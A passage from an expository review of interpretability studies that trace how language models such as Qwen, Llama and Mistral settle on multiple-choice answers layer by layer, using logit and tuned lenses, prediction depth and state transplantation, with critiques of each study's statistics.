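| | CommonsenseQA | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45 | 1.73 |
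| | SuperGPQA | 33 | 27% | 36% | 41% | 2.12 | 1.74 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | QASC | 20 | 38% | 56% | 62% | 1.86 | 1.32 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 20 | 30% | 46% | 49% | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 20 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| | SuperGPQA | 20 | 27% | 33% | 37% | 2.08 | 1.50 |

Qwen fits the description best. Its ranking settles at layer 25 on all four datasets, and on CommonsenseQA its accuracy rises from 26%, close to guessing, to 87%. The 11 layers after that change the number of correct answers by only one.

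A settled ranking does not show that the model's answer is right. On SuperGPQA, the averages and standard deviations imply that Qwen's final choice already ranks first at layer 25 on 96 of the 100 questions. Qwen's final answer is wrong on 59 questions, so at least 55 of those wrong answers already rank first at that layer.

The captions describe the accuracy figures inconsistently. Two describe them as measurements at the hard decision layer and the layer just before it. Two others, which cover some of the same figures, describe them as averages over all the layers before the hard decision layer and over all the layers from it onwards. If the figures are averages, accuracy could have risen more gradually than the table suggests. The ranks don't have this problem, because the paper clearly gives them for single layers.

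The ranking settles at a smaller fraction of the network's depth in the larger models: 56% in Llama (8 billion parameters), 63% in Mistral (7 billion), 69% in Qwen (4 billion) and 80% in Granite (2 billion). Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that models with more capacity select an answer earlier. But with only four models, a perfect ordering by size, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in twelve. The models also come from four companies and differ in their training, so size may not be the cause.

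### Fine-tuning, labels and the number of options

To see whether further training moves the layer, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction, the product of two narrow matrices, to each adapted weight matrix. They trained a separate version for each dataset, with one pass over 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

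Qwen's layer stayed at 25 throughout, and Llama's stayed at 18 on three datasets. On SuperGPQA, Llama's layer moved from 23 to 18, although the paper's text says the layer does not shift.

The two models may differ in the layers where their accuracy gains arise. On QASC and MMLU-Pro, Qwen's final accuracy rose by 8 points, and most or all of that gain was already present at layer 25. Llama's final accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points on the three datasets where the layer at which its ranking settled did not change, but its accuracy at layer 18 changed by −5 to +2 points. With so few questions, each of these differences could be due to chance, but together they suggest that Llama's layers after the 18th still help to choose the answer.

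The paper concludes from the fine-tuning test that the architecture, rather than training, determines the layer at which the ranking settles. Light fine-tuning can't show this, because most of what the model learned in its original training remains. Llama and Mistral have the same number of layers and a very similar design, yet their rankings settle two layers apart.

The ranking still settled at layer 25 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama when QASC questions had three or five options. Before that layer, accuracy stayed near chance, at 32% to 34% with three options and 22% to 24% with five.

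Replacing the letter labels with Arabic or Roman numerals didn't change the layer either, but it did change the size of the gain there. With Arabic numerals, Qwen rose from 31% to 73% at layer 25 and finished at 75%. With Roman numerals, it rose from 27% to 57% at that layer and gained another 20 points afterwards. Llama with Roman numerals gained 14 points at layer 18 and 17 points after it. The researchers suggest that Roman numerals may be rarer in the multiple-choice questions used for training.

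Wiegreffe and colleagues found that less familiar labels can delay the choice. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. Ranking only Q, Z, R and X would not show this earlier phase, because one of them always ranks first among the four, even when all four are far less probable than A.

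Results from Wiegreffe and colleagues, however, support the claim that the layer does not depend on the dataset. In each of their three models, largely the same layers mattered most for MMLU, everyday sentence completions and a simple task of copying a colour from the prompt.

### How abrupt the change is

The definition would return a layer even for a model that settled gradually, because every falling curve has a steepest point. A better test of abruptness is the share of the chosen letter's remaining distance to rank 1 that the model covers in that one layer. On CommonsenseQA, the chosen letter's average rank in Qwen goes from 2.42 to 1.01, which is 99% of the distance. Across the four datasets, the share is 94% to 99% for Qwen, but only 44% to 69% for Llama, 34% to 60% for Granite and 54% to 68% for Mistral.

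We can also estimate how many questions did not yet have the final choice ranked first. On MMLU-Pro, the final choice has an average rank of 1.97 at Llama's layer 18, with a standard deviation of 1.05. Only certain mixtures of ranks 1 to 4 give both figures, and in all of them another letter ranks above the final choice on 47 to 61 of the 100 questions. So about half of the final choices were not yet ranked first at the layer where the model supposedly commits to them. On QASC and CommonsenseQA, the same calculation gives about a third. For Qwen, it gives between one and seven questions, depending on the dataset.

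This matters for the paper's practical suggestion that one could cut the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 44% of the network in Llama, and keep competitive accuracy. Reading Llama's answer at layer 18 with the logit lens amounts to making that cut. If the accuracy figures are for single layers, the cut would lower Llama's accuracy by 14 to 17 points on QASC, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, and Qwen's by at most 3.

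Llama's result on SuperGPQA doesn't fit a fixed decision point. The steepest fall comes at layer 23 instead of 18, and accuracy then drops from 41% to 32% at the output. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. Whether chance could explain the drop depends on how many answers changed, but the paper gives only the totals. If nine answers turned from right to wrong and none the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 22 turned wrong and 13 turned right, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

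The move to layer 23 may be due to chance. Llama's average rank on SuperGPQA had already fallen to 2.11 just before that layer, so part of the fall came earlier. If the falls at layers 18 and 23 were similar in size, a few questions could have determined which was steeper. Resampling the 100 questions many times and recomputing the layer of steepest fall each time would show how stable the result is, but the paper reports no such check.

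### What an average over questions hides

An average across questions can look stable while the answers to individual questions are still changing. The invented example below shows the rank of the letter the model finally chooses on each of four questions.

| After layer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |
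| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Layer 4 is the hard decision layer because the average falls sharply there and barely moves afterwards. However, only on question 4 does the final choice take the lead for good at that layer. It does so at layer 5 on question 1, layer 6 on question 2 and layer 7 on question 3. On questions 2 and 3, the final choice loses an earlier lead and then regains it, so each question has two decision flips after layer 4.

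Even with Qwen's low average ranks, an answer could lose the lead and regain it on many questions. If the average rank stayed at 1.05 for ten layers after layer 25, another letter could rank first on up to five of the 100 questions at each layer. If those were five different questions each time, the answer would have lost and regained the lead on 50 questions.

Averaging can also mislead in the opposite direction. If every question settled abruptly, in a single layer, but that layer varied from the 18th to the 27th, the average would still slope down gently over ten layers. We therefore can't tell from the average whether Llama's curve comes from abrupt decisions at different depths or from gradual decisions on every question.

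To tell these cases apart, we need the settling layer of each question. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) use such a measure, the saturation layer, in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*. It amounts to the prediction depth of Kim and colleagues applied to the whole vocabulary. Lioubashevski and colleagues measured it on 60,000 tokens of news text in the 48-layer version of GPT-2. In their examples, the model's final prediction was "artist" at two positions in the same text, but the model settled on it at layer 25 at one position and layer 40 at the other.

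Multiple-choice questions in a fixed template are more alike than positions in a news article, so the layer at which the ranking settles may vary less between them. In a first attempt to go beyond this format, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had Qwen answer GSM8K maths word problems in free text. They examined the layers as it produced the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token. On average, the top token again stabilised around layer 25, but less distinctly than with option letters, and the lower-ranked tokens showed no clear pattern. They present the result as preliminary.

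Lioubashevski and colleagues also found that tokens tend to settle in order of rank, starting with the top token. This agrees with the Qwen result, where the chosen letter was steadier after layer 25 than the other three. However, they saw the same order, down to the fourth token, in an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so tokens can settle in this order without the network making a meaningful decision. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows, which makes it harder for later layers to displace a token with a clear lead.

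This order depends partly on which tokens they analysed. They left out every token whose top prediction settled in the last 15% of the layers, so that there would be enough layers to study after it settled. Their results therefore cover only predictions that settled before that point.

### What a rank loses

The chosen letter has rank 1 exactly when its margin is positive. When it trails, its rank shows how many options are ahead of it, which the margin does not. But the rank doesn't show the size of a lead, so leads of 0.01 and 5 both give rank 1.

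Ranks can be misleading when many layers contribute to an answer, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that replace parts of a model's internal state. A rank changes only when one option overtakes another, so the layer where this happens looks decisive, while layers that contributed just as much seem to do nothing. When GPT-2 medium completed a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, for instance, the rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 but did not reflect the other changes in its score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using the difference between logits instead, because it also shows partial progress.

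A bias towards one letter can make the top-ranked answer change at the same layer on many questions, even when the correct letter gains steadily. Suppose that the logit lens gives A an extra 3.0 at every layer, and that each layer adds 0.7 to the correct letter. After layer 4, the correct letter has gained 2.8, so A still ranks first on every question, and accuracy is 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters. After layer 5, the gain is 3.5 and accuracy is 100%. On questions whose answer is not A, the correct letter's margins over A after the first five layers are −2.3, −1.6, −0.9, −0.2 and +0.5, so layer 5 contributed no more than the others.

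A bias of this kind can't fully explain Qwen's jump. In the example, the chosen letter has an average rank of 1.75 before it takes the lead, because only A is ever ahead of it. Qwen's average just before layer 25 is 2.2 to 2.5, much closer to what a random order would give. But the published ranks don't show whether the leads are large immediately after the jump or grow over the next ten layers.

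Rankings and margins can also develop at different times during training. Wiegreffe and colleagues examined Olmo's base model at several points in its training, which lasted about 652,000 steps. By step 100,000 it ranked the letters well enough to score highly on the colour task. The margin between the chosen letter and the others became large only much later.

Many of Mistral's paths fail Rana's stability test although its ranking settles by layer 20. This may be partly because ranks don't show margins. A letter can rank first through all the remaining layers with a lead below Rana's minimum of 0.3. Also, on roughly 17 to 42 of the 100 questions, depending on the dataset, another letter ranks first at layer 20.

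Both ranks and margins depend on what information the lens can decode. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token at a middle layer. The model may therefore already have settled on an answer before the hard decision layer, even if accuracy there is only 25%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this directly in Olmo. They ran the model on two versions of a question, with the correct answer under a different letter in each, and copied the residual stream at the last token from one run into the same layer of the other. Copying before layer 24 had little effect on the model's answer, but from layer 24 onwards the model gave the letter from the run that supplied the copy. The choice was therefore in the residual stream at least two layers before the letter's score rose sharply at layers 26 and 29.

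Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not intervene in their models, so layer 25 in Qwen could be where the model makes the choice, or where it puts an earlier choice into a form that the output matrix can read.

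## Tuned-lens studies of how options are gathered and whether wrong answers settle later

The layer where a ranking appears to settle depends partly on the lens, because the plain logit lens can miss an answer that the model has already selected. Two studies from 2025 used the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's vector before decoding it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, examined what happens before a model selects one of the options. Kim and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to see whether the wrong ones settle later.

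### Common words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues studied the base models GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, had each model predict the next token and recorded the top token after every layer.

The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. After Pythia's first layer, one of them ranks first in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the output. In Llama3-8B, the share falls from 57% to about 30%. Pythia's output differs from the first layer's top token in almost 80% of cases where that token is very common, and in nearly all cases where it is rare. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". On their account, the early layers have little context and so favor common words, which later layers replace with words that fit.

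Their "decision flip rate" is the share of cases in which a layer's leading answer differs from the final output. It does not count how many times the leading answer changes between that layer and the output.

The pattern also depends on the lens. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues put this down to the logit lens failing to decode those layers, which is plausible, but the tuned lens has its own reason to show common words. Suppose that an early layer contains no information about the next token. The lens can then only give one distribution $q$ for every text $x$, and its training looks for the $q$ that is closest on average to the model's final distributions $p_x$:

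$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_v p_x(v)\log p_x(v) \;-\; \sum_v \bar p(v)\log q(v),$$

where $\bar p(v)$ is the average final probability of token $v$. Only the last term depends on $q$, and the total is smallest when $q = \bar p$. The top token is then the same very common word for every text. So a layer that contains nothing useful looks just like a layer that guesses common words.

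Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on the lens. In the first, the lens gave each token about the same average probability at early layers as the model does at the output. But the calculation above shows that training would produce this match even for an empty layer. In the second, they retrained the lens on Pythia with the weight of "the" in training cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This is better evidence, because a lens that only filled in averages should have pushed "the" far down. It isn't conclusive, because the lens's correction changes the whole vector before it reaches the output matrix, so training on similar words such as "a" could also raise "the".

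### Gathering the options, then choosing

Gupta and colleagues used four tasks with fixed sets of answers. One was MMLU, with the letters A to D. The others were judging whether a text is positive or negative, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each prompt began with four worked examples. The team tracked each permitted answer's rank in the whole vocabulary, averaged over the questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had ranked the four letters only against each other, which can't show when the letters overtake unrelated tokens.

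On average, the permitted answers rise to the top of the vocabulary ranking first, usually within the first half of the layers, and then compete with each other until the last layer. In Pythia on MMLU, the leading letter keeps changing, with A favoured in the middle layers and C and D in the late layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" leads until the last layer. These biases toward particular answers are extreme in GPT2-XL and weaker in the larger models.

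Without using a lens, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also found a change at the midpoint of Llama 3.1, where the size of layers' outputs drops. The same drop appears in Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. This fits a division into two stages but doesn't show what either half computes.

Gupta and colleagues describe the second stage as reasoning between the options, which is more than their results show. They give no accuracy for these tasks, and Pythia may score close to chance on MMLU. Belrose and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 21.4% for the larger Pythia 12B on LogiQA, a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. The lead may therefore change among A, C and D because the model's preference for certain letters shifts, with little relation to the question. These changes are also in averages, so they don't show how often the lead changed on any one question.

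An average rank over a whole vocabulary is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. If a letter ranks second on 99 questions and 10,000th on one, its average rank is about 102. On most questions, gathering may therefore finish earlier than the average suggests.

Gupta and colleagues defined a transition layer to locate the boundary between the stages. It is the first layer where the permitted answers fill the top four places for MMLU, or the top two for sentiment. They compared it with the results of activation patching, which replaces parts of a model's internal state. The transition layer predicted the change of stage well in GPT2-XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B but failed in Llama3-8B.

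The failure seems to come from the strict definition. On MMLU, three of the four answer letters reach Llama3-8B's top four early, but a lower-case copy of a letter sometimes takes the remaining place. In a sentiment example from Gupta and colleagues, "positive" leads from layer 19, but "neutral", which isn't a permitted answer, is still second at layers 27 and 28. One stray token can delay the measured transition by many layers. Llama3-8B is the newest of the four models, so the evidence for a sharp boundary is weakest in the model closest to the instruction-tuned ones in the other studies.

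### Margins before the labels reach the top

The answer margin compares the options only with each other, so it can't show which stage the model is in. Let $S_\ell$ be the total probability that the lens gives to all the labels after layer $\ell$, and let $q_\ell(x)$ be option $x$'s share of that total. The option's probability in the whole vocabulary is $S_\ell\, q_\ell(x)$, and the margin of the correct option $c$ is

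$$m_\ell = \log\frac{S_\ell\, q_\ell(c)}{\max_{x\neq c} S_\ell\, q_\ell(x)} = \log\frac{q_\ell(c)}{\max_{x\neq c} q_\ell(x)}.$$

The labels' total probability $S_\ell$ cancels out of the margin. Suppose that B is correct and has 70% of this total, while the other labels have 10% each. The margin is 1.95 whether the total is 98% or 0.02%, but the lens gives B a probability of 69% in the first case and 0.014% in the second. Before the labels reach the top of the lens's ranking, the margin compares tokens that the model would not yet produce.

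In an MMLU example that Gupta and colleagues print for Llama3-8B, the top token at layer 4 is "A", followed by "The", a quotation mark and "someone". Given the other tokens, "A" is probably the first word of a sentence and not an answer label. At layer 10 the top token is an opening bracket, with digits also in the top four, and from layer 21 it is "B". A path of margins could mislead here, because it would show option A leading at layer 4 and the model later reversing its preference to B.

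The tuned lens can make this worse. It is trained on general text, where some of the four letters are more common than others. If an early layer contains little information, the lens's output reflects those average frequencies and ranks the same letter first on every question. The top letter must then change at a later layer whenever the model's final answer is a different letter. This may explain part of Pythia's preference for A in the middle layers.

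A count of flips is easier to trust if it starts only once the labels hold, say, half of the total probability. This problem probably doesn't affect most of the results in the earlier sections. Rana's stability test covers the last quarter or so of the network, and the four hard decision layers lie at relative depths of 56% to 80%, after the labels usually reach the top ranks in Gupta and colleagues' models. Flips in the first half of the network are more doubtful. They could still reflect a real early preference for one option, but showing that later layers use it would require an intervention.

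### Average paths for right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues asked whether a model processes a question differently when it doesn't know the answer. They tested Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna 13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct on questions from 11 datasets covering science, common sense, logic and reading comprehension. The datasets make up 17 test sets, because some have several parts, or versions with and without a supporting passage. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered with a single label token, which left between 1,116 and 14,032 answers per test set.

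They tracked the probability, among the labels, of the one the model finally chose at each layer, and averaged these paths over all the test sets, separately for right and wrong answers. In each model, the chosen label's probability rises abruptly and then stays well above that of the other labels. The rise comes at similar layers for right and wrong answers, but afterward the average for wrong answers remains lower.

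Some of this agreement comes from the method. Both averages track the label the model ends up preferring, so both must start near chance and end higher. They could still differ in the layer where they rise and in how high they are afterward, but only the height clearly differs.

Pooling the test sets also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because easy sets supply most of the right answers and hard sets supply more of the wrong ones. A difference between right and wrong answers could therefore come from the subject or the number of options. These effects could also hide a difference within each set.

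### How much later wrong answers settle

For individual questions, Kim and colleagues use prediction depth, the layer from which the top prediction stays the same to the end.

Researchers first used prediction depth to estimate how difficult an example is for an image classifier. Belrose and colleagues tested the measure on Pythia 12B by finding the training step after which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. On all 11 tasks they report, questions that the model learned later in training also had a greater prediction depth under the tuned lens, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. If models tend to get difficult questions wrong, we would expect wrong answers to settle later.

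For each model and test set, Kim and colleagues calculated the correlation between prediction depth and whether the answer was wrong. A positive correlation means wrong answers settle later.

| Model | MMLU | Average of 17 test sets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.332 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.480 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.217 | 0.233 | 0.047 | 0.363 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.139 | 0.163 | −0.045 | 0.408 |
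| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.265 | 0.253 | −0.168 | 0.484 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.364 | 0.245 | −0.083 | 0.464 |

Kim and colleagues write that 80% of the correlations are below 0.300 and 97% are positive, but in their published table, 58 of the 85 values (68%) are below 0.300 and 81 (95%) are positive. Wrong answers still settle later almost everywhere, and the relation is stronger than the paper's text suggests.

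The size of the difference is easier to judge in layers. If a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, the correlation $r$ and the gap in average prediction depth $\Delta$ are related by

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{s}\sqrt{w(1-w)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of prediction depth over all the answers. The average of the 85 correlations is 0.23. With half of the answers wrong, this means a gap of 0.46 standard deviations, or nearly two layers if $s$ is four. For roughly bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen wrong answer would settle later than a randomly chosen right one about 63% of the time. That is too weak to pick out individual errors, but it is a real difference. The conclusion that models settle "largely independent of output uncertainty" describes the average curves better than it describes these correlations.

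The correlations also don't show that prediction depth helps identify wrong answers once the final margin is known. Wrong answers end with a lower average probability, and an answer with a narrow final lead has often only just taken the lead. Late settling could simply reflect that narrow lead. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal final margins would test this, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

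### Lucky guesses and confident errors

Kim and colleagues use a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacked the knowledge it needed. This mislabels some right answers and some wrong ones. A model can guess correctly, and it can also be confidently wrong because it has learned something false.

Lucky guesses matter for their evidence that stronger models behave differently. They measured ability on each test set with Cohen's kappa, which is accuracy adjusted for chance. With $n$ equally likely options it is

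$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}.$$

Within a model, the higher kappa is on a test set, the later wrong answers settle relative to correct ones. The trend is significant in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and just misses significance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct ($p$ = 0.06). Kim and colleagues take it as preliminary evidence that more competent models adjust their processing more to uncertainty. However, the comparison is between tasks within one model rather than between models, and the two largest models, Vicuna 13B and Mistral-Nemo, show no significant trend.

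The gap between when right and wrong answers settle would widen with kappa even if the way a model handled known and unknown questions never changed. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so that kappa equals $k$. Its answers settle at layer 18 on average when it knows and at layer 22 when it guesses. If $k$ is 0.2, accuracy is 40% and half of the right answers are lucky guesses. Right answers then settle at layer 20 on average and wrong ones at layer 22, a gap of two layers. If $k$ is 0.8, only 6% of the right answers are lucky guesses, and the gap grows to almost four layers. The gap widens here only because fewer of the right answers are lucky guesses, so the trend with kappa is not good evidence of a new ability.

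Confident errors may settle as early as right answers, which makes the two harder to distinguish by timing. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) describes 73 sound clips that a model identified correctly from the audio but not from a written caption. In 59% of these cases, the wrong concept had taken over by a relative depth of 20%, about where correct answers first emerge, and the model usually didn't revise it. The test used an audio model and a special kind of error, so the share may be quite different for exam questions.

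Gupta and colleagues found something similar in fact recall. When Pythia recalled a fact correctly, a one-token answer became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15, and the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25. When it recalled a fact wrongly, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers on average. They suggest that producing a wrong fact may take less computation.

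A fairer test of uncertainty would sort questions by how uncertain the model's answer is, regardless of whether the answer is right. One could measure this by asking each question several times with the options in a different order and checking whether the answer stays the same. Kim and colleagues call for tests with several levels of uncertainty and for separate treatment of errors about facts the model has learned.

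### Whether the tuned lens makes paths look alike

Kim and colleagues trace the model's final answer back through the layers with a lens trained to predict that answer. If the lens shows the answer before the model has fully formed it, the chosen label will appear to rise too early, whether the answer is right or wrong. Barez and colleagues caution that the tuned lens mainly indicates what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing. The lens could also hide reversals like those in *Wrong Before Right* (2026), where the plain logit lens shows the model preferring a wrong answer partway through the network before late layers correct it.

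*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that answers become readable at earlier layers under the tuned lens. It also tested whether the layer where an answer is most readable is the best one for steering, which means adding a vector to the internal state to push the model towards an answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the plain logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21 instead of 24, and steering at layer 21 had just 8% of its best effect. The test favours the logit lens because steering works through the directions that the logit lens reads, but the result still shows that an answer can be readable at a layer where it isn't easy to change.

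Other results show that the tuned lens can reveal a good early answer that the model later abandons, rather than simply copying the output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave a model sequences from an artificial random process with known probabilities for the next symbol. Tuned-lens readings from early and middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. In three models, accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the output.

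The tuned lens can also make an answer seem to settle later than it does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduced a lens that stops information from moving over from earlier tokens after a chosen layer but keeps the model's later MLP blocks. In GPT2-XL, this lens's prediction error fell below 0.01 around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens's error stayed above that level even at the last layer. By around layer 35, then, the final position already contained nearly everything the model needed for its output. Some of the late refinement that Gupta and colleagues describe may therefore be the model converting an answer that is already settled into output scores.

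It is hard to predict how much the choice of lens will affect a particular result. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens changed little in an exploratory check on 100 yes/no questions. Prediction depth, the layer at which an answer settles, can be far more sensitive to the lens. Belrose and colleagues compared it with the training step at which Pythia 12B learned each example. On one task, detecting duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens, so examples learned later tended to appear to settle later with the tuned lens but earlier with the logit lens.

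Heavy smoothing is unlikely in Kim and colleagues' results, because the chosen label still rises abruptly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also found steep changes with the plain logit lens in related models. The similarity between right and wrong answers is less certain. Kim and colleagues trained the two Mistral lenses on Wikipedia articles, which look very different from exam questions that end in an opening bracket. They also report no paths from a second lens. Reading the same forward passes with the logit lens or the Jacobian lens would show whether right and wrong answers still rise at the same layers.

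## Wrong preferences in the middle layers that late layers correct

The average paths that Kim and colleagues plotted can't show whether a model that answers correctly preferred the wrong word in earlier layers. Deng looked for such cases in *Wrong Before Right*, a July 2026 preprint that covers 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Deng reports that models often prefer the wrong word for a stretch of middle layers before late layers correct it. A right answer reached this way would depend on the late layers, though the output wouldn't show it, and damage to those layers should make it wrong sooner than other right answers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found in *Overthinking the Truth* that late layers can also do harm. When the worked examples in a prompt had wrong labels, late attention heads copied those labels, and GPT-J did better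 on all but one dataset if the researchers read its answer after layer 16.

### Pairs of texts with opposite answers

Deng's main test set has 278 pairs of short texts. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, but a small change, such as a negation, reverses which of two words is right. Let $a$ be the right word for the first text $s_1$, and $b$ the right word for the second text $s_2$. At each layer, we take the margin of $a$ over $b$ in both texts and subtract one from the other:

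$$D_\ell = \big[z_\ell(a \mid s_1) - z_\ell(b \mid s_1)\big] - \big[z_\ell(a \mid s_2) - z_\ell(b \mid s_2)\big].$$

This is a difference-in-differences, a calculation economists use to remove anything that affects two groups equally. The sign of $D_\ell$ shows whether the change in the text has moved the preference in the right direction (positive) or the wrong one (negative).

In an invented pair of prompts, "The gate is not locked. The gate is" should continue with "open", and "The gate is not open. The gate is" should continue with "locked". Suppose the model has six layers and favours "open" by 1.5 in every reading, perhaps because the word is more common.

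| After layer | Lead of "open" in the first text | Lead of "open" in the second text | $D_\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | +1.3 | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −1.2 |
| 4 | +1.4 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 6 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +4.0 |

The last column shows a wrong preference that grows up to layer 3 and is gone by layer 5. The middle layers of this model promote whichever word the text has just mentioned, and only the late layers adjust for "not". The bias adds 1.5 to each text's column and cancels in $D_\ell$. It is largely why the right word seems to lead at every layer in the first text, while the wrong word seems to lead until the last layer in the second.

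Deng's wrong dip measures how far $D_\ell$ lies on the wrong side of zero between 25% and 90% of the network's depth. The commit depth is the relative depth at which the preference switches to the right answer and stays there. In the example, it is 83%.

The size of a dip depends partly on how the pair is constructed. If the two texts were "The gate is locked" and "The gate is not locked", a layer where "not" had no effect would give both the same margin, and $D_\ell$ would be zero. In the pair above, the same lack of effect makes $D_\ell$ negative. Deng's set combines negations with changes of value, so an average dip over the set reflects how a model handles that particular mixture.

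A negative $D_\ell$ means that the wrong word leads in at least one of the two texts, but a positive $D_\ell$ doesn't mean that the right word leads in both. After layer 5 in the table, $D_\ell$ is +2.0 although "open" still leads in the second text. The commit depth can therefore come before the layer where the right word leads in both texts.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a large gap of this kind at the output layer. They gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a version without "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, the negation moved the preference in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs (a positive $D_\ell$ at the last layer), but the model preferred the right word on only 50.5% of the negated prompts.

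### Testing the dip by transplanting a state

Subtracting one text's score from the other's removes a bias that affects both equally, but the lens may also misread a middle layer in ways that differ between the two texts. Deng therefore checked the dip with the method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which decodes a state by placing it in a different prompt and letting the model continue from there. This method doesn't apply the output matrix to a middle layer.

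Deng runs the model on one of the texts and copies the residual stream at a middle layer. Deng then runs the model on a neutral prompt and replaces the vector at one position with this copy. The remaining layers process it as usual, and Deng compares the two candidate words at the model's real output. With states from the middle layers, the model produces the wrong word.

The late layers still run after the transplant, but they can no longer attend to the original text. The model then prefers the wrong word, which suggests that the correction depends on information the late layers normally get by attending to that text.

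Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after a transplant can add information. A preference that comes only from the neutral prompt has little effect here, because it affects both texts in a pair about equally and mostly cancels in the difference. It is harder to rule out the opposite error, in which the later layers hide a preference that the middle layers had. If late MLP blocks can correct the preference without further information from the text, they will also do so in the neutral prompt, and the transplant will show no dip even though the middle layers preferred the wrong word.

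More general evidence also suggests that transplanted states are readable. From layer 10 upwards, Ghandeharioun and colleagues predicted four models' final tokens more accurately by transplanting states into a prompt of repeated tokens than by using the logit lens or a trained linear correction.

The check matters most for Llama, where the logit lens shows a dip of 0.72, about thirty times the 0.023 found by transplantation. A difference in scale between the two methods can't fully explain this, because the ratio between their results varies by model. On 142 held-out texts, the lens reading is about 15 times the transplantation result for Llama-3-8B (0.716 against 0.049), but less than four times for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.487 against 0.129). The two methods also rank these models in opposite orders. Deng concludes that comparisons between model families need an intervention.

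The subtraction removes any constant bias towards particular words, like the one Belrose and colleagues found in GPT-Neo-2.7B, so such a bias can't explain the error in Llama. The remaining error depends on the text. It could arise, for example, if Llama's middle layers store the choice along a direction that the output matrix partly decodes as the opposite choice.

Results from the tuned lens are inconclusive because they depend on the lens's training text. The dip shrank when Deng trained the lens on the task, but returned with a lens trained on general text.

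The difference arises because the lens learns to match the model's final output, which is nearly always right on this task. The lens can therefore learn to turn a state that contains both "not" and "locked" into "open" at a layer where the model hasn't yet done so. General text contains few examples from which to learn this step. The smaller dip is thus weak evidence against a wrong preference in the middle layers.

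### Instruction-tuned models and their base versions

Deng used transplantation to compare instruction-tuned models with their base versions. In Qwen2.5, instruction tuning barely changes the dip at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It increases the dip by 0.140 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.182, the largest increase, at 32 billion. Instruction tuning also increases the dip by 0.058 in Mistral-7B but decreases it by 0.028 in Llama-3-8B.

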